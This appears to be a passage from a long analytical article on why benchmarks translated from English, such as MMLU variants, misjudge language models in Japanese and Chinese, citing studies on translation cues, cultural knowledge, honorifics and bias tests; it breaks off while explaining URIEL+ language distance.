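Developers have also used translation to make training data, which affects what a translated test can detect. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, trained eight models to follow instructions in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They trained some versions on examples written by native speakers and others on examples translated from English.

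Qwen1.5 4B, one of the eight models, gained most clearly from native examples on two exams written in Chinese. The version trained on native examples scored 65.3% on one and 66.2% on the other, about six points more than the versions trained on translations. On a machine-translated MMLU, averaged over the three languages, the advantage was less than two points. A developer who had only the translated MMLU would have concluded that it hardly mattered whether the training data was native or translated.

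The wording of the training data was probably not the main cause. Native examples also cover different subjects from translated ones. Chen and colleagues translated the native examples into another language and back, which adds traces of translation but keeps the subjects. Models trained on the result still did better than models trained on examples translated from English. The form of the test also mattered, since native examples gave a large advantage on XQuAD, which is translated but requires the model to write out its answer. These models are at least two generations out of date, so the experiment is mainly useful as a warning that a translated multiple-choice test can miss a difference that shows up on other tests.

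### An attempt to measure the effect in Chinese

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tried to put a number on the effect of English traces. They mostly used 228 items from OpenAI's Chinese translation of MMLU, four from each subject. Their starting point is an equation:

observed score − score on natural wording = cue effect + error effect

The score on natural wording is what a model would get if someone had written the same items in ordinary Chinese. The cue effect is the gain from English patterns that remain after translation, and the error effect is the change, normally a loss, from meanings that translation distorted.

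English-like wording can raise a model's score on translated questions while translation errors lower it, so the two effects can partly offset each other. Suppose a model would score 80% on naturally worded questions. If English-like wording adds 3 points and translation errors remove 5, the model scores 78%. If reviewers then correct every error but leave the English-like wording, it scores 83%. The corrections make the score less accurate, because it is now three points too high instead of two points too low.

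The equation also has no separate term for an item that keeps its meaning but is worded so awkwardly that the model gets it wrong. Such a loss can count as a negative cue effect, but then the cue effect is a sum of gains and losses.

Nobody has a naturally worded copy of the whole benchmark, so Lin and colleagues used four indirect methods.

| Method | Comparison | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
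| Back-translation | English originals against the Chinese items machine-translated back into English | The round trip removes English cues and nothing else | Originals 2.2 points higher |
| Annotation | Ratings of how visible the English is in each item against its back-translation gap | Raters notice the cues that models use | No usable result |
| Native control | Translated MMLU against exam questions written in Chinese | The tests are equally hard and cover similar ground | −12.5 to +4.0 points, depending on the model |
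| Naturalised wording | Translated items against the same items rewritten in more natural Chinese | Rewriting changes only the wording | +10.3 points on "high-residue" items, −1.5 on "low-residue" items |

The back-translation figure comes from three OpenAI models and also includes items from Belebele, the reading test. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.1 to 4.4 points. Without GPT-5.4 mini, which often failed to give a readable answer, the estimate is 1.5 points and the interval includes zero. Mistakes or clumsy English in the back-translation would also lower scores, so Lin and colleagues treat the method as a noisy upper bound on the cue effect. While checking the items, they found two Chinese history questions that were entirely different from the English questions with the same numbers.

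They had designed the annotation method for at least two bilingual people, but instead used one language model, which rated 30 items. Of the 26 items with complete ratings, 25 showed no back-translation gap, which left almost no variation in the gap to correlate with the ratings.

### The comparison with native Chinese exams

As the native control, Lin and colleagues used the Chinese part of INCLUDE, a collection of regional exam questions originally written in 44 languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with differences calculated before rounding.

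| Model | Translated MMLU | INCLUDE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 78.2 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4 | 64.5 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.3 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 76.7 | 84.5 | −7.8 |
| Qwen Max | 72.7 | 85.1 | −12.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 61.2 | 57.2 | +4.0 |

Only the differences for DeepSeek Chat and Qwen Max are statistically distinguishable from zero. They are large enough that they could affect which model someone chooses, because GPT-4o leads Qwen Max by almost six points on the translated test but trails it by about seven on the native one.

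English cues are a poor explanation for this reversal. If they had inflated the OpenAI models' scores, those models should have done clearly better on the translated test than on the native one, but they did about equally well on both. DeepSeek Chat and Qwen Max, which their developers optimised for Chinese, may read natural Chinese better, or they may know more about what Chinese regional exams ask. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the two tests differ in subject, difficulty and wording.

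### What happened when the wording became more natural

Only the fourth method keeps the content of each item fixed. DeepSeek Chat rewrote a sample of the translated items in more natural Chinese, and GPT-4o approved every rewrite. Two people then checked 50 of them. The first, one of the paper's authors, rejected one because it had lost the numbered statements that the options referred to, which made it unanswerable. The second, who was stricter, passed 46.

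Across all the rewritten items, five models scored an average of 2.5 points higher, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. Scores rose by 10.3 points on high-residue items but fell by 1.5 points on low-residue ones, so natural wording seems to help on the questions with the strongest traces of English.

But Lin and colleagues labeled items by how models had answered them, not by their wording. An item was high-residue if all three OpenAI models had answered it correctly in English and at least one had failed it in Chinese. It was low-residue if all three had answered it correctly in both languages. Even if the rewriting does nothing, choosing items this way produces a gain on the high-residue items and a loss on the low-residue ones through regression to the mean.

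A simple calculation shows how. Assume that three models each have an 80% chance of answering any item correctly, and that small changes in wording tip the result at random. All three will be right on 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the items. On the remaining 48.8%, their average accuracy must be

(0.80 − 0.512) / 0.488 = 0.59, or 59%.

If every item is then reworded, for better or worse, accuracy returns to 80% in both groups. The items with a failure gain 21 points, and those that every model had answered correctly lose 20. The expected gain in the experiment is smaller, because real models are less random than this and two of the five were not used to select the high-residue items. It is unknown how much of the 10.3 points this effect explains. A better design would have readers select items by their wording, or would use some models to select items and others to measure the gain.

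Even a genuine gain from rewriting would not show that English cues help models, because removing helpful cues should lower the score. It would at most be evidence of the opposite, that unnatural wording had been holding the models back. Lin and colleagues describe the back-translation and rewriting results together as small positive contrasts, but only the back-translation result could be evidence that English traces help. This objection does not undermine the paper's general conclusion that there is no fixed number of points to subtract from a translated score.

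### Answers that the software could not read

Some of the apparent effects of wording came from the scoring. The team's software looked for the first letter from A to D in each reply, but GPT-5.4 mini's replies to 17.5% of the Chinese MMLU items were empty, probably because it had reached its output limit while reasoning.

GLM-4.5 caused a larger problem. In an early run, a programming error gave the rewritten options two labels each, as in "A. A." followed by the text, and English-centred and Chinese-optimised models seemed to respond differently to natural wording. After the correction, this difference was no longer statistically significant, and GLM-4.5 gave a readable letter only 34% of the time. Lin and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. If they include the 41 items on which it can be scored, the overall gain from natural wording is 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to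 7.0. Whether the gain is statistically significant therefore depends on whether GLM-4.5 is included.

### Omitted subjects

Tests translated from English can also leave out skills that Japanese requires. An English author never has to choose an honorific verb or decide whether a sentence needs a subject, so a translated question tests these skills only if the translator happens to introduce them. The usual multiple-choice format makes the omission worse, because a model that answers with a letter writes no Japanese.

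Ordinary Japanese very often omits subjects and objects. *To Drop or Not to Drop?* (Ishizuki, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 37.5% of subjects, objects and indirect objects are omitted in the annotated corpus it used, including about half of all subjects. Native speakers agree closely on when to omit them. Five students judged 2,373 cases without knowing what the original writer had done, and their combined decisions matched the writer's 97% of the time. GPT-4, asked to make similar judgments, did no better than a partly random rule. That result is from an early model and may partly reflect how the questions were asked, but the corpus figures show how unusual a text becomes when a translator keeps every English pronoun.

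Understanding a sentence with missing pronouns is a separate skill, and the most detailed recent evidence comes from Chinese. Asked "Did you see Bill today?", a Chinese speaker can reply with just "saw", leaving out both "I" and "him". In *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, Li, Chen and He (2026) tested seven models on news, conversations, blogs and magazines. When the researchers marked an omitted pronoun and asked what it referred to, the models answered correctly between 25% and 32% of the time. The researchers also had the models translate Chinese text into English, which usually requires supplying the missing word. Two bilingual judges checked the translations of 120 sentences and found that the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had translated 43.6% of the omitted pronouns correctly.

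Some of the other tasks in that study, such as marking every place where a pronoun is missing, are difficult even for trained linguists. The translation results are harder to dismiss because people use these models to translate. Newer models may do better, and Japanese may be easier in one respect. According to *Zero-pronoun Data Augmentation for Japanese-to-English Translation*, an honorific verb can indicate that the missing subject is the person addressed. A translated item with plain verbs throughout gives a model no practice in using that clue.

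### Honorifics

Tests of honorifics have to specify who is speaking to whom. Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation*, built one from Japanese emails in six kinds of status relationship. Models write emails for these situations, and an automatic method scores how well the language suits the relationship. They conclude that current models still miss cultural nuances. Writing an email is much closer to everyday use than answering a multiple-choice question, but the scores are reliable only if the automatic method can tell one level of politeness from another.

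*LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of in-car assistants, found that language models used as judges confused two polite styles, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, in Korean, which also marks politeness in verb endings. Adding a simple program that checks the endings raised agreement with human judges on honorifics from 0.69 to 0.94. A similar check could catch a plain verb in a Japanese business email. It would help less with respectful and humble verbs, because a correctly formed humble verb is still wrong if its subject is the client, and Japanese often omits the subject.

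Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested both honorifics and omitted subjects. Each item has two scenarios and two possible continuations, and the model is scored on whether it gives the correct continuation the higher probability, so choosing at random would score 50%. TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model, chose the correct honorific continuation for 55.4% of items in one scenario and 33.9% in the other. For omitted subjects, the figures were 60.7% and 46.4%.

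Braun puts more weight on how often the model's preferred continuation changed with the scenario, which was 92.9% of the time for honorifics and 76.8% for omitted subjects. These rates are hard to trust because the 42.9% reported for a third set of items, about indirect refusals, is inconsistent with the model almost never preferring the correct continuation in either scenario. Its preference must have changed almost always if the two scenarios have different correct answers, or almost never if they have the same one. The study also tested only one very small model on 56 items per skill, all written by Braun, so it is more useful as a test design than as a measurement.

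### Small words that English hides

Particles are another part of Japanese that English items seldom test. Mikami and Yanaka (2026) report results for a more recent model in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*. They expanded a set of sentence pairs by Japanese linguists to 5,737 pairs, with help from GPT-5.1 and checks by native speakers. For each pair, a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open.

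The Japanese sentence *Taro-shika ko-nakatta* means "only Taro came", even though its verb is negative. Replacing *shika* with *wa* changes the meaning to "Taro did not come". The two Japanese sentences contradict each other but differ by only one particle, whereas their English translations look quite different. Someone translating "only Taro came" into Japanese could also use *dake*, another word for "only", with a positive verb, and the translated question would then not test whether a model can tell the two similar sentences apart.

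GPT-5.2 answered 85.1% of the pairs correctly, and a small model from the LLM-jp-4 family answered 82.9%. On the 1,057 pairs that involve presupposition, which is something a speaker takes for granted, they scored 41.5% and 34.0%, where guessing among three answers would give 33%. GPT-5.2 must therefore have scored about 95% on the other pairs. A typical presupposition item uses *Taro-mo ki-ta kamoshirenai*, "Taro might have come too". A speaker who says this takes for granted that somebody else came but leaves open whether Taro did. The models often failed to infer that somebody else came.

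The weakness may not be specific to Japanese, because English "too" carries the same assumption. Testing the models on matching English pairs would show whether they have trouble with the particle *mo* or with presupposition in any language.

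## Knowledge of Japan that translated tests leave out

The third premise behind a translated score is that the questions cover what users in Japan need, but translated questions may not.

Some of the failure comes from imported content, material about another country that remains in the test after translation, such as the question about a lease in Texas. The rest comes from absent content, material about Japan that the test's English-speaking writers had no reason to include, such as when residents must join the national pension, how much money a guest should bring to a wedding, or which prefecture Nagoya is in.

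A test translated from English gives a model points for knowing about the United States, but the model loses none for knowing little about Japan, because the test has no questions about it. Better translation fixes neither problem, since it changes only the wording of existing questions. Deleting every question about Texas would stop the test from rewarding knowledge of Texas, but would not add any questions about Japan.

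Many questions have neither problem. Algebra is the same in Japan as in the United States, and some people in Japan do need to know about US law.

### How much of MMLU depends on a particular culture

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how many of MMLU's questions require knowledge of a particular place or culture. They took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in total, and recruited 200 professional and community annotators. At least three annotators read each question in English and tagged it if a correct answer requires knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A tag counted if at least half of the question's annotators chose it. Singh and colleagues call questions with any of these tags culturally sensitive and the rest culturally agnostic.

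By this definition, 792 of the questions, or 28%, are culturally sensitive. The share in all of MMLU may differ, because its subjects vary in size and the sample gives them equal weight. More than half of the sensitive questions are in the humanities, where 442 of 650 have the label. In science, technology and mathematics, fewer than one in thirty questions have it. Every sampled question in Moral Scenarios, a subject about whether an action is wrong, is culturally sensitive because the instruction refers to moral standards in the US.

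The culture in question is usually American. Western culture accounts for 86.5% of the culture tags, and 73.9% of the questions about Western culture require knowledge of the United States. South Asia accounts for 4.0% of the culture tags and East Asia for 3.1%, and 17.9% of the Asian tags are for Japan. Even if all 792 sensitive questions had a culture tag, only about ten would be about Japanese culture at these percentages.

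In a Japanese translation, then, the label mostly marks imported content. It does so imperfectly, since a question about Buddhism can receive the same label as one about the US Congress. It also cannot measure what the test leaves out, because annotators can only label the questions in it.

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on all the annotated questions, then separately on the agnostic and sensitive ones. An average of 3.4 models changed rank on the agnostic questions, by 3.7 places in total, compared with 5.7 models and 7.3 places on the sensitive questions. In Japanese, models changed rank only on the sensitive questions.

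Some of this difference arises because agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the full ranking. Scores on the sensitive questions are also noisier because there are fewer of them. For a model with 65% accuracy, the standard error is 1.7 points on the 792 sensitive questions and 1.1 points on the 2,058 agnostic ones. Singh and colleagues also made a smaller benchmark with 200 questions of each kind per language. Rankings on its sensitive questions were still less stable, particularly in languages with little training text, so the effect is probably real but smaller than the averages suggest.

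If a model rises in the rankings on the sensitive questions, that mostly reflects more knowledge of the United States, so it would be a mistake to choose the model for Japan on that basis. The sensitive questions are not especially hard either. In the larger set, models scored higher on them than on the agnostic questions, probably because models do better in the humanities and social sciences than in medicine and science. But in the smaller, balanced set, models scored lower on the sensitive questions.

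### Knowing Japanese and knowing Japan

A model can read Japanese well and still get questions about Japan wrong because it knows little about the country. Another model may know a lot about Japan but struggle to use that knowledge in Japanese. To tell these two problems apart, a researcher needs questions about Japan and an English-speaking country, all asked in both Japanese and English.

| | Asked in Japanese | Asked in English |
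|---|---|---|
| About Japan | 日本の国民年金には何歳から加入するか | At what age do people join Japan's National Pension? |
| About the United States | アメリカの公的年金は最も早くて何歳から受け取れるか | What is the earliest age for claiming a US Social Security pension? |

The answers are 20 and 62, whichever language the question is in. Different patterns of right and wrong answers suggest different explanations.

| Japan, in Japanese | Japan, in English | US, in Japanese | US, in English | Likely explanation |
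|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | right | Knows both facts and can use both languages |
| wrong | wrong | right | right | Reads Japanese but does not know the fact about Japan |
| wrong | right | wrong | right | Knows both facts but has trouble with Japanese |
| right | wrong | right | right | Can recall the fact about Japan only in Japanese |
| right | wrong | wrong | right | Can recall each fact only in the language of its country |

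A translated test and its English original provide results for only the two columns about the United States. Three of the five patterns have identical results in those columns, including the pattern in which the model does not know the fact about Japan. Someone who saw only the translated score would give all three models full marks.

Researchers compare accuracy over many questions of each kind, because a single answer may be right by luck or wrong through a faulty translation. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, did this with 79 models and 13 languages, including Japanese. They used culturally agnostic questions from Global MMLU in place of questions about the United States. Their local questions came from tests written in each language, and native-speaking annotators picked out the ones that depend on local culture. Claude Sonnet 4 translated these into English,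 and the annotators discarded poor translations.

The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues didn't compare raw percentages. They used a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Each language model gets a separate ability for each kind of question in each language. The researchers then calculated

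knowledge gap = (local questions: local language − English) − (general questions: local language − English)

The second bracket estimates how much weaker the model is in the local language, regardless of subject. Subtracting it should leave any advantage of asking about a place in its own language.

Models were almost always better in English on general questions, but the knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language. In the group with Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic, results in the local language averaged 0.54 lower than in English on general questions and 0.22 higher on local ones. At those averages, a model with an 80% chance of answering a general question correctly in English would have about a 70% chance in the local language, while a 60% chance on a local question in English would rise to about 65%.

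The method probably exaggerates the knowledge gap, because the general questions were translated from English into Japanese and the local questions from Japanese into English. Suppose that translating a question lowers a model's score by *t*, that the model's general weakness in Japanese lowers it by *p*, and that asking about Japan in Japanese raises it by *k*. The Japanese score minus the English score is then −*p* − *t* on general questions and −*p* + *k* + *t* on local ones. Subtracting the first from the second gives *k* + 2*t*, which overstates *k* by twice the effect of translation. Removing bad translations makes *t* smaller, but even a careful English version of *kōshinryō*, such as "renewal fee", may fail to elicit what a model has learned about the Japanese term.

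The evidence for Japanese is also limited, since the study had only 73 local questions in that language. For a model that answers half of them correctly, the standard error of its score is about six percentage points.

A model can know a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly in Japanese. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on factual questions in Japanese rose from 35.4% to 45.6% when the model also explored each question in other languages. But the same procedure raised accuracy in English from 44.5% to 53.9%. Much of the improvement in Japanese may therefore come from more attempts at each question, and only a little from knowledge the model could not retrieve in Japanese.

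### How Japanese adaptations responded

JMMLU, the Japanese version of MMLU by Yin and colleagues, addresses imported content more than it does missing content about Japan. Translators removed unsuitable questions, but only four of the 56 subjects, with 589 of the 7,536 questions, are about Japan.

Because those 589 questions are such a small share of the test, a model that improved from 50% to 90% on them would gain only about three points overall. The four are also school subjects, which cover only part of what adults ask about. A civics exam may cover the pension system, but it is unlikely to cover how to handle the pension paperwork after changing jobs.

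In *JMMMU*, Onohara, Miyai and colleagues (2024) kept translated questions separate from questions written for Japan. Their benchmark tests models that can interpret images as well as text, and most of its questions include a picture, diagram or table. They started from MMMU, an English test of university subjects, and judged that six of its 30 subjects, including art, history, literature and sociology, were too unfamiliar to people in Japan. They translated 720 questions from the other 24 subjects and replaced the six with 600 new questions on Japanese art, Japanese heritage, Japanese history and world history as Japanese textbooks present it.

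Nineteen university students, including the authors, revised GPT-4o's translations, replaced English words inside the images, and converted dollars to yen at 100 yen to the dollar to keep the calculations simple. The translated part is therefore lightly localised. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 19 models.

| Model | 720 questions, in English | Same questions, in Japanese | 600 new questions |
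|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1 | 51.8 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.1 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.1 | 44.2 | 60.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 45.1 | 38.5 | 43.0 |
| EvoVLM JP v2 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 45.2 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by 1.2 points on the translated questions and by 15.7 on the new ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro trails Claude by 6.4 points on the translated questions but leads it by 9.3 on the new ones. EvoVLM, trained on Japanese as well as English data, is likewise 6.3 points behind LLaVA-OneVision on the translated questions and 2.2 ahead on the new ones, though a lead that small could be chance.

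The table shows that a translated test can hide a large difference between models in the same language. All these models date from 2024, so it is no guide to which one to use now. The reason for the difference is less certain. GPT-4o led Claude by 24 points on heritage and 21 on art but only four on Japanese history. Many heritage questions require a model to recognise a temple or shrine in a photograph, so some of the lead may come from better image recognition rather than wider knowledge of Japan.

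Developers still use JMMMU, and *JMMMU-Pro* (2025), an image-based successor, calls it a foundational benchmark for Japanese multimodal models. Adaptation has also spread beyond exam questions. *J-tau* (2026) is a fully localised test of AI agents that talk to users and operate software. Other teams have written tests entirely about Japan, such as JamC-QA.

### Questions about local facts in many languages

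*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores on Japanese cultural knowledge, covering 21 models and published in July 2026. The benchmark has 1,064 questions, 83 of them in Japanese, across 11 language groups. Native speakers wrote the questions from sources in their own language, such as the collections of Japan's National Diet Library. Each question has one short answer that does not change over time, and the model has to write it rather than choose from options.

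Models may decline to answer, so the main score combines two percentages. If *c* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and *g* is the share it gets right among those it attempts, the score is

*F* = 2*cg* / (*c* + *g*)

Guessing at every question lowers a model's *g*, and declining to answer too often lowers its *c*. The table shows the score for seven of the models. The English and Japanese columns are based on different sets of questions, each about the cultures where people speak that language.

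| Model | All languages | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8 | 62.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.9 | 57.2 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.8 | 60.5 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 42.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 40.2 | 54.8 | 16.4 |

Japanese is the lowest-scoring language for 18 of the 21 models, but the Japanese questions are also harder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that more of them concern obscure history and systems of belief. The low scores therefore don't show that models know less about Japan than about Thailand or Indonesia. The team also tested draft questions on three models and flagged the easy ones for possible revision or replacement, which makes all the scores lower than they would be on a random sample of local questions.

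Comparing models on the same Japanese questions avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 are 2.4 points apart on the English questions and 22.2 apart on the Japanese ones. With only 83 questions, chance could explain a gap of a few points, but 22 points is too large a gap to put down to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead should be treated with more caution because the model also marked the answers. It only had to check whether each answer matched the reference, which leaves less room for favouritism than judging quality would.

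Letting models search the web may not make up for missing knowledge. In the MSQA experiments, a standard search system raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite by four to five points but did not help DeepSeek-V3.2. The team found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so a search that favours English pages would often miss the answer. However, they tried only one search system and could not connect the strongest model they tested to it. A better system might help much more.

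MSQA includes no translated questions, so it cannot measure how misleading a translated test would be. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) directly compares local questions with translated ones. It contains 500 local questions in each of 31 languages, including Japanese. Annotators rated paragraphs from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language on a scale from 1 (very local topics) to 5 (worldwide topics), and the team discarded those rated above 3. Native speakers then wrote questions about the remaining paragraphs. Professional translators also translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, so each of those languages has both a local set and a translated set.

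The English questions went through the same filter for local topics, so their translations consist largely of content foreign to speakers of the target language. For some languages, a model's scores on the translated and local sets differed by more than 20 points. GPT-4o's differences ranged from 22 points in one direction to 14 in the other, and nearly cancelled out when averaged over all the languages. Because the difference varied so much between languages, no fixed correction could turn a translated score into a local one.

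The order of the 11 models, however, was the same on both sets. This is evidence against the claim that translated tests lead people to choose the wrong model, and Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated data may be good enough for comparing models. But the ranking uses each model's average over all the languages, so a model could gain ten points in Japanese and lose ten in Thai on the local questions without changing its average. The reversals in JMMMU occurred within Japanese, and the ranking in Japanese is what matters to a user in Japan.

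Hupkes and Bogoychev also had the local questions translated into English, so that results on questions about a place could be compared in its own language and in English. On average, the three best models scored between 3.1 and 6.4 points higher in the local language. Of the questions they answered correctly in at least one language, even these models answered fewer than half correctly in both. In a similar check on MSQA, however, Chen and colleagues found that translation into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5. Whether a fact about Japan is easier to get out of a model in Japanese than in English probably depends on the model and the fact.

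MultiLoKo also had a scoring problem specific to Japanese. The software accepted only exact matches with a list of correct answers, but chat models often ended their answers with *desu*, roughly "it is", because a bare noun can sound impolite. Hupkes and Bogoychev had to remove the word before scoring so that correct answers would not be marked wrong.

### Stereotypes that English tests do not cover

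Translated tests of social bias cover stereotypes that concerned their English-speaking authors, so they can also omit ones that are common in Japan, such as assumptions about regional dialects or rank. *JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tests for Japanese stereotypes using short dialogues written by six native speakers. Each dialogue has a biased and an unbiased reply. In one, a user wants to greet a white exchange student who is joining his class. One reply suggests greeting the student in English, and the other suggests Japanese. The English greeting counts as biased because nobody has said that the student speaks English.

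The team made eight versions of each of the 152 dialogues by varying the instructions and the order of the replies. Nine models that handle Japanese chose the unbiased reply between 13% and 33% of the time, when random choice would give 50%. Japanese annotators chose it 91% of the time. On three bias tests adapted from English, the same models mostly scored between 50% and just over 80%. A developer who used only the adapted tests would have thought these models fairly safe.

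The difference in content explains only part of this gap. The writers tried each dialogue on GPT-4o and kept it if GPT-4o chose the biased reply. Otherwise, they revised it up to three times and discarded it if GPT-4o still chose correctly. This kind of selection lowers scores on any subject. A model that makes a biased choice in 20% of ordinary dialogues would score 80% on a representative test and 0% on a test made only of its failures. Other models trained on similar text are likely to fail many of the same items. The adapted tests did not go through this selection, so the gap reflects both the Japanese content and the selection for difficulty.

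The number of revisions is more informative. GPT-4o resisted through more revisions in dialogues about religion and race than in those about ethnicity and region. Developers may have trained it mainly against the stereotypes that English tests cover, but Shiotani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The replies in JUBAKU may also differ in ways other than bias. *A Japanese Benchmark for Evaluating Social Bias in Reasoning* (2026), which uses JUBAKU's dialogues as a starting point, notes that one reply sometimes makes a more useful suggestion. A model might pick the English greeting because it seems the better conversation opener. In the newer test, both replies give the same advice and only the reasons differ, so a model has to choose between a stereotype and a fact about the situation. Like JUBAKU, the newer test collects cases that GPT-4o got wrong, so low scores would also overstate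 how often models are biased in ordinary use.

### When local questions change the choice of model

How much the missing content matters depends on how often users ask about Japan. Suppose 30% of the questions a company's users ask are local ones about pensions, leases or city offices, and the rest are general. Model A correctly answers 90% of the general questions and 50% of the local ones, while Model B correctly answers 88% and 70%.

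A translated test with only general questions puts A ahead, by 90% to 88%. For the company's users, the results are

A: 0.70 × 90 + 0.30 × 50 = 78.0%

B: 0.70 × 88 + 0.30 × 70 = 82.6%

B serves them better, even though it scores lower on the test. A leads by two points on general questions and B leads by 20 on local ones, so B is the better choice whenever local questions make up more than 2/22, or about 9%, of the total.

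Imported content can make the wrong choice look even safer. If 28% of the test were about the United States, and A answered 95% of those questions correctly and B 80%, A's lead would grow from 2.0 points to 5.6. Without those questions, A would still lead by 2.0 points.

Adding a few Japanese questions may not be enough either. If 7.8% of the questions were about Japan, as in JMMLU, A would still lead by 0.3 points. If 45% were, as in JMMMU, B would lead by eight. The total therefore depends on a ratio that the test's makers chose, which may not match how anyone uses the model. With separate scores for general and local questions, a company can apply its own ratio, estimated from a sample of its users' questions. It may also want to give some mistakes more weight, since a wrong answer about a pension deadline can harm a user more than one about a shrine.

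## How scores differ across languages, and whether distance from English explains it

The strongest models now score almost as high in Japanese as in English on translated tests. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* reports results for the company's four current models on Global MMLU, Singh and colleagues' 42-language version of MMLU. The table gives each result as a percentage of that model's English score.

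| Model | English | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

These figures are ratios to the English score. If Fable 5.2 answers 95% of the English questions correctly, it answers about 94.5% of the Japanese ones correctly, a difference of roughly one question in 200. An accuracy near 95% is realistic, because the previous version, Fable 5.1, averaged 94.0% over all 42 languages, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

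### Scores near the ceiling

Scores this high cannot be used to rank the major languages. Fable 5.2's scores in German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean are within 0.1% of each other. On a test of 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU's, that is a difference of at most 13 questions, while each score has a standard error of about 27 questions.

Anthropic also left out questions that safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, at most 1.7% of the questions for any score. If 1.7% of the Japanese questions were left out and the model would have got them all wrong, its accuracy in Japanese would be 92.9%, not 94.5%. That is an extreme case, but it shows that the exclusions could change the Japanese score by more than the gap between the two languages. Some of the remaining mistakes must also come from errors in MMLU's answer key, which lower a model's score however good its Japanese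 is.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) classes both Global MMLU and OpenAI's MMMLU as no longer challenging for the best models. Artificial Analysis independently ranks models on *Global-MMLU-Lite*, a smaller version of Global MMLU with 400 questions per language. In May 2026, the top three were all Google models, with average scores within one percentage point of each other (92.2% to 93.2%). With 400 questions, a score of 93% in Japanese alone has a standard error of 1.3 points.

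Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that Claude Mythos 5 averaged 93.2% on Global MMLU, which is translated from English, and 90.5% on INCLUDE, which uses exam questions originally written in each language. The two tests cover different languages and subjects, so the 2.7-point gap does not measure the effect of translation.

Clear differences remain for smaller models and for languages with little text. If Haiku 5.5 scored 90% in English, its accuracy would be 87.7% in Japanese and 78.3% in Yoruba. Grammar explains this pattern poorly. Haiku did equally well in Japanese and German, although German is much closer to English. Its two worst languages, Swahili and Yoruba, put the verb between the subject and the object, as English does. It scored higher in Japanese and Korean, which put the verb at the end but have far more text online.

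The gaps were larger quite recently. In the October 2025 version of *Multilingual support*, Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 89.1% of its English score in Korean. In the June 2026 version, the best results relative to English were 96.9% in Japanese and 80.3% in Yoruba. The best Yoruba figure rose by about 18 points between the two versions. But the earlier results came from the human-translated MMLU in 14 languages and the later ones from Global MMLU, so these pages don't show how much of the rise came from better models and how much from a different translation.

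### How URIEL+ measures distance

To test whether distance from English lowers scores, researchers need a numerical measure of distance. Many get it from URIEL, a database that describes languages as lists of numbers, or from its successor URIEL+, which Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024) built by adding five more databases. Each grammatical feature is recorded as answers to one or more yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A feature with several possible values, such as the position of the adjective, has one question for each value.

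Six such questions are enough to show the method.

| | English | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object after verb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Object before verb | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prepositions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Postpositions (particles after the noun) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adjective before noun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adjective after noun | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each column is a vector. The cosine distance between two vectors *x* and *y* is

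1 − (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|)

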